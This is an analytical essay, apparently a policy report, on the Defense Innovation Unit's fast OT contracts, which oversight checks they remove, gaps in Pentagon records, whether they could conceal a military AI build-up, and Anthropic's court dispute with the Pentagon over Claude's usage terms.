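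DIU is also trying to remove obstacles other than slow contracting. In August 2026 it set up the Bridge Program to help companies with security clearances, cybersecurity approval and testing. Everything a company submits through the CSO must be unclassified, so a start-up may build a prototype without fully understanding what the military needs. *DIU moves to prototype new contract model that will fast-track security clearances* (Vincent, 2026) describes a plan in which start-ups would share details of their products and DIU would sponsor them for a temporary facility clearance, which lets a company take part in classified discussions. A separate defence agency would still decide whether each company qualified. That agency says it has already cut the time for such clearances to between a sixth and a fifth of what it was, mainly by running its checks in parallel.

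In October 2026 Owen West took leave from DIU to run the Pentagon's programme for unmanned systems. West's deputy, Travis Metz, a former venture capital investor, became acting director, according to *Travis Metz to lead DIU as Owen West takes ‘leave of absence’* (Vincent, 2026).

### What another government could copy

The CSO is the easiest part to copy. Its rules are public and fit in 11 pages. Hegseth has already made the CSO and OT agreements the default way to buy software across the department, and DIU trains contracting staff from elsewhere in the Pentagon to use them. Another government would need the legal power to negotiate contracts freely and to move from prototype to production without a second competition. Many governments would probably have to change their procurement laws first.

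Good staff are harder to reproduce. DIU looks for people who know both the military and the technology industry, and Congress has given it special hiring powers to recruit them. They write the problem statement, persuade companies to apply and recognise weak products. Without such staff, a five-page brief would give officials too little information to choose well. A smaller country might do better with one strong team serving several ministries than with an innovation office in each.

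DIU has also depended on support from the top. Its budget grew fivefold in the year after it began reporting to the Secretary of Defense again, although Congress supplied much of the increase without a request from the Pentagon. This dependence makes DIU vulnerable to changes of leadership. Four people have led it since August 2025, so a two-year prototype project begun that summer could already be under its fourth director. In his first memo to staff, quoted by DefenseScoop, West said DIU would not keep "quality science projects on life support without 4-star equivalent sponsorship". That policy should prevent some waste, but it also favours ideas that senior officers already like.

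Whether a prototype reaches production probably depends most on the partner's budget. When DIU began a project on cyber threats in 2021, US Cyber Command was ready to pay for both the prototypes and their later use, and three of the four prototypes had reached production by September 2024. The two underwater drones for the Navy were finished in 2019, but one did not get a production contract until 2023. GAO does not explain the delay, and two projects are too few to show that budgets matter most, but DIU officials acknowledge that the "valley of death" between prototype and production can stop a working prototype. DIU now requires every project to have a partner that could plausibly buy the product in quantity. A government copying DIU should do the same from the start, and give those partners some money they can commit within the year.

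## Which checks the fast contracts remove, and whether they could hide a military AI build-up

DIU's agreements appeal to companies because every term is negotiable, but this puts more responsibility on the officials who write them. A standard contract under the FAR already includes the government's protections, while in an OT agreement an official has to think of each one and persuade the company to accept it.

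The most valuable protection is probably certified cost data. The Truth in Negotiations Act of 1962 makes companies certify their costs on large contracts where competition does not keep the price down. If the figures are wrong, the government can adjust the price. Congress passed the law after revelations of overcharging, mostly by defence contractors, as Toh and Ayoub recount. OT agreements are exempt from the Act. The table lists other differences, most of which officials described to auditors for GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025).

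| | Standard contract | OT agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Cost data | Company certifies its costs above $10 million, unless competition or an exemption applies | No certification by default |
| Accounting | Federal cost accounting standards cover certain non-commercial contracts | Company can usually keep its commercial accounts |
| Competition | Formal rules for inviting and judging bids | Officials design the contest |
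| Audit | Pentagon auditors can step in fairly easily | Depends on the terms |
| Ending the deal | Normally only the government can cancel | Some agreements let the company withdraw |

Some checks remain. The Pentagon can sign an OT agreement for a prototype only if a nontraditional defence contractor or non-profit research institution takes part, if all the main participants are small businesses or nontraditional contractors, if industry shares the cost, or if a senior official approves it because of exceptional circumstances. Production deals that follow a prototype and are likely to cost over $100 million need written approval from senior officials. The Pentagon also sends Congress a yearly report on its prototype agreements, and GAO and the Pentagon's inspector general can investigate them.

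The condition about nontraditional contractors is easy to meet. A company counts as nontraditional if it has gone at least a year without a defence contract subject to the full cost accounting standards, so Microsoft qualifies. About 94 per cent of OT money from 2021 to 2024 went to agreements that reported significant work by at least one such company, but the Pentagon doesn't know how much of that $59 billion these companies received.

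Standard contracts have lost some of the same protections. Congress has raised the threshold above which contractors must supply certified cost data from $100,000 to $10 million, and has exempted nontraditional contractors and commercial products. Toh and Ayoub report that the vast majority of Pentagon contracts now require no certified data, and that the department used the commercial exemption to buy licences for Palantir's Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven. A small AI company would therefore avoid the requirement under either kind of contract. OT agreements make the most difference when a large company builds an expensive system with no real commercial equivalent.

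### Gaps in the Pentagon's records

Spending through OT agreements grew from $1.8 billion in fiscal year 2016 to over $18 billion in 2024. DIU's $1.7 billion over eight years is a small part of that spending, since the whole Defense Department committed $62.9 billion between 2021 and 2024 alone.

Prototypes took 90 per cent of that larger sum, and GAO found that the Pentagon could not say how many of them had led to production. The department tracks production under OT agreements but has no reliable way to track standard production contracts that follow a prototype. Staff compile a list of these contracts by hand for the yearly report to Congress. They listed 48 for the 2023 fiscal year, but only seven were standard production contracts, an error officials attributed to accidentally leaving a field out of the form.

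About half of the prototype money goes through consortia, groups of companies whose manager passes work and payments to the members. In 395 of the 2,431 consortium records that GAO checked, the federal database listed the manager instead of the company doing the work. Those records covered $911 million, or 6 per cent of consortium spending over two years, so the gap is fairly small. Contracting officials usually have the missing names in their own files. Toh and Ayoub write that most OT money has gone to the largest traditional defence contractors, but GAO's figures are too incomplete to confirm this.

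GAO also looked at 18 weapon programmes that had used OT agreements for prototypes. These were mostly missiles, artillery and satellites, and GAO did not choose them to represent the whole department. Ten had moved to standard contracts for production or planned to, partly because officials wanted to see the contractor's costs and avoid paying too much. Army officials on some programmes had wanted to stay with OT agreements, but their leaders told them the programmes were too expensive for that. Officials thought OT agreements were better suited to producing existing commercial products, which would include much AI software.

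Policy is moving towards wider use of these agreements. In April 2025, a month after Hegseth made them a default for software, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to prefer them for defence purchases in general. But one part of the department told GAO that it had already turned down some requests for production agreements because it had too few experienced staff.

That July the Pentagon hired OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI under OT agreements worth up to $800 million in total. The companies were to build prototype AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, for "a variety of mission areas". The sum is less than 5 per cent of a year's OT spending. The vague purpose is more of a concern, because it gives legislators very little to judge the results against.

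### DIU's AI guidelines and the Army's headset

The Pentagon adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020, and in November 2021 DIU turned them into worksheets for its suppliers. The questions covered topics such as possible harms, plans for handling errors, and ways to measure performance, and took roughly two to six hours to answer for each stage of a project. In remarks carried by Federal News Network, a DIU speaker described the worksheets as guidelines based on experience with companies, "not as DoD policy".

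Eleven companies tried the worksheets in 2022. Toh and Ayoub say that contractors tended to leave out sensitive information or even basic details of how their algorithms worked. The Defense Innovation Unit's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence 2022 in Review* gives a milder account, saying that some first answers were too short to assess and that one company hesitated to explain how it checked for bias. The company's concerns went away once DIU promised confidentiality and explained that it did not need the source code.

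More worryingly, in many cases the Pentagon lacked the staff or tools to monitor an AI system after delivery and was "dependent on vendors to self-monitor". DIU's customers rarely set aside money for monitoring. As far as DIU knew, nobody in the defence establishment had ever carried out an AI audit of a deployed system. DIU deserves credit for publishing this about its own projects, but in 2025 it took the guidelines off its website, and Toh and Ayoub could not tell whether it still follows them.

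The Army signed a production agreement for Microsoft's headset long before it had tested the headset adequately. It had worked since 2018 on an augmented-reality display to help soldiers understand their surroundings and find targets. In 2021 it gave Microsoft a ten-year OT production agreement worth up to $21.9 billion. The Pentagon's inspector general found in 2022 that officials had not defined basic measures for testing whether soldiers would be comfortable using the headset. At a hearing in 2023, Representative Robert Wittman said the headset had "left the majority of soldiers reporting at least one physical impairment". Anduril, a newer defence company, took over as lead contractor in 2025.

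By April 2025 the Army had committed about $1.4 billion, less than 7 per cent of the ceiling, so the ceiling greatly exaggerates the loss. A standard contract might not have prevented the loss either, since officials can forget to set measures under any kind of contract. Pentagon officials similarly told GAO that a well-written OT agreement cannot make up for a poorly planned purchase. The inspector general, GAO and Congress did expose the failure.

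### The argument about a secret build-up

Toh and Ayoub worry mainly about waste, unsafe weapons, harm to civilians and lost privacy. Their findings also supply most of the premises for arguing that a government could acquire a large military AI capability before its legislature knew about it. They do not make this more alarming argument themselves. They come closest when they quote Ashley Deeks, a legal scholar and former White House lawyer, who warns that "adding black box AI into the existing black box of national security" could lead to a spiral of secrecy and abuse.

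Only a small number of companies make the most capable models, so a government can get a lot of capability from them through a few agreements. OT agreements let it sign quickly on terms that it negotiates in private. The military keeps its inventories of AI systems secret, and Pentagon organisations with intelligence missions can classify some or all of their AI spending. The office that oversees the testing of major weapons has 268 systems to watch, but Hegseth has halved its staff and ended its contractor support. A large capability could therefore be in use before legislators found out.

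Good evidence supports each premise, but the conclusion is an inference that depends on Congress being unable to see what the public cannot. Congressional committees do review classified budgets, and since 2025 the Pentagon has also had to tell the defence committees when it waives its senior review of autonomous weapons. Toh and Ayoub reply that legislators often lack the expertise, resources or incentive to examine secret programmes properly. That is plausible, but failing to ask about a programme is different from having no way to learn about it.

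The cuts to the testing office also support the argument less than they seem to. The office mainly judges whether weapons work, and it does not keep a list of everything the Pentagon buys. Having fewer testers makes an unsafe system more likely to reach soldiers but probably does little to hide a purchase from Congress.

A defender of the fast contracts can point out that secrecy comes from classification, not from the type of contract. Any classified contract stays out of the public databases. The CIA built and flew the U-2 in secret in the 1950s, more than 30 years before Congress first let the Pentagon's research agency use OT agreements. The bulk surveillance that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 did not depend on OT agreements, and abolishing them would not limit the government's power to classify. But OT agreements could still make a secret programme quicker to start and leave fewer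 cost records for an auditor to find later.

DIU would be a poor place to hide a build-up because it publishes its problem statements and invites any company to respond. But these postings do not show how many copies the military later buys or how it uses them, and most OT money goes through other offices. In-Q-Tel keeps some of its investments secret, so it could hide more, but it has far too little money to fund a large build-up on its own.

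Large computing projects are hard to hide because they need land, power and enormous numbers of chips. A government would therefore probably struggle to train its own leading model in secret, but it could more easily hide its use of a model that a company has already trained. In 2020 US intelligence agencies awarded cloud computing contracts reportedly worth tens of billions of dollars over 15 years, and the military has a separate arrangement worth up to $9 billion. An agency could probably expand its use of AI greatly under such contracts without building anything that outsiders would notice. There would still be limits, because running thousands of AI agents also takes a lot of computing power, and the supplier would know roughly how much its customer was using.

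A defender of the fast contracts can also point out that buying too slowly puts the military at a disadvantage. This is a reason to accept some risk in return for speed, but it does not show that the risk is small. It also does not justify every gap in oversight, since keeping an accurate list of contracts would hardly slow a purchase.

A more modest version of the argument survives these replies. Legislators could learn very late how much the military depends on commercial AI because the Pentagon keeps poor records and the systems spread quickly. Congress got wrong information about the 48 contracts in the 2023 report without anyone having to hide them. There is much better evidence for this kind of ignorance than for a deliberate build-up that fast contracts made possible.

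### Whether a supplier can act as a check

Suppliers know what they have sold, so their terms of use might restrain a government when its own oversight fails. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the best test of this so far. The company had loosened its terms for national security customers but still banned using its model, Claude, for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts.

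Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the sequence of events from the court's opinion. On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company until 27 February to accept the new language. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth determined that Claude was a significant supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

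A federal appeals court rejected Anthropic's challenge to the decision on 25 September, by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a national security risk under a 2018 law on the security of government supply chains. On 13 October the company petitioned the full court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also argues that the ruling conflicts with a California federal court's decision on a parallel designation.

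Morse (2026) argued on 20 November in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full D.C. Circuit will probably review the ruling, because it has reversed decisions favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018.

A supplier's terms are currently a weak check on what the military does. The Pentagon could turn to the three other companies it had hired in July 2025, and all of them can now see what might happen if they refuse. Anthropic's restrictions also still allowed many military uses. Toh and Ayoub report that the Pentagon used Claude to analyse intelligence and identify targets for its strikes on Iran in February 2026.

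The terms worked better as a source of information. Because Anthropic refused, the public learned that the Pentagon wanted to use commercial models without the companies' restrictions, and two courts examined how the Pentagon treated a supplier that objected. A hidden build-up that depended on several large AI companies would run a similar risk of exposure, although a company satisfied with its contract would have little reason to speak publicly.

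The Pentagon also has a reasonable case against relying on suppliers to limit how it uses AI. Voters do not choose the executives of AI companies, and those executives can change their terms whenever they like. A commander may not want a company to decide during a war which lawful operations its software will support. But an "any lawful use" term prohibits only what the law already prohibits, and Toh and Ayoub argue that existing law and policy leave large gaps on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

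### Proposed remedies and their costs

The easiest remedy is better record-keeping. GAO recommended that the Pentagon systematically track standard production contracts that grow out of OT prototypes, and that it accurately report which consortium members do the work. The Pentagon agreed to both. Contracting officials already hold much of the information, so the changes would mainly take staff time and some database updates. Congress separately gave the department until December 2025 to set up a way to track awards to nontraditional contractors and small businesses.

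Toh and Ayoub also propose that the military publish unclassified summaries of its AI inventories, with basic details of how it uses and tests each system. They accept that some details must stay secret, but an adversary might learn something useful from even a short summary. Giving the relevant congressional committees a full classified inventory would avoid most of that risk, and would more directly address the fear that Congress does not know what the military has.

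Their proposal on prices is harder to support. They want Congress to lower the threshold for certified cost data from $10 million to $750,000. Officials on one programme told GAO that providing this data and meeting other FAR requirements had added as much as three months, and small companies often lack the accounting systems required for government work. A lower threshold would also leave OT agreements exempt unless Congress changed that rule too. It would make more sense to require cost data in large OT agreements with companies such as Microsoft, which can afford the accountants, and to exempt start-ups.

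Toh and Ayoub also want the Pentagon to expand the testing office that Hegseth cut and have it test more AI systems under realistic conditions. This would cost money and delay some projects, but finding out late that soldiers cannot comfortably use a product can be expensive too, as the headset shows. DIU's 2022 review suggests ways to limit the burden: quickly assessing risk to decide which projects need close review, sharing monitoring tools at little or no cost to each project, and agreeing on a plan for the safety work before a project starts so that companies can include it in their price.

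Finally, Congress could put limits on military AI into law instead of leaving them to company terms or internal policy. Toh and Ayoub suggest starting from Senator Peter Welch's AWARE Act, a bill that would require yearly risk assessments from the Pentagon. They also want Congress to define how much human judgement an autonomous weapon must allow and to ban types that allow less. Laws are slow to write and hard to revise, so a detailed rule could soon be out of date. Congress would also need more technical staff to write such rules and understand the assessments.
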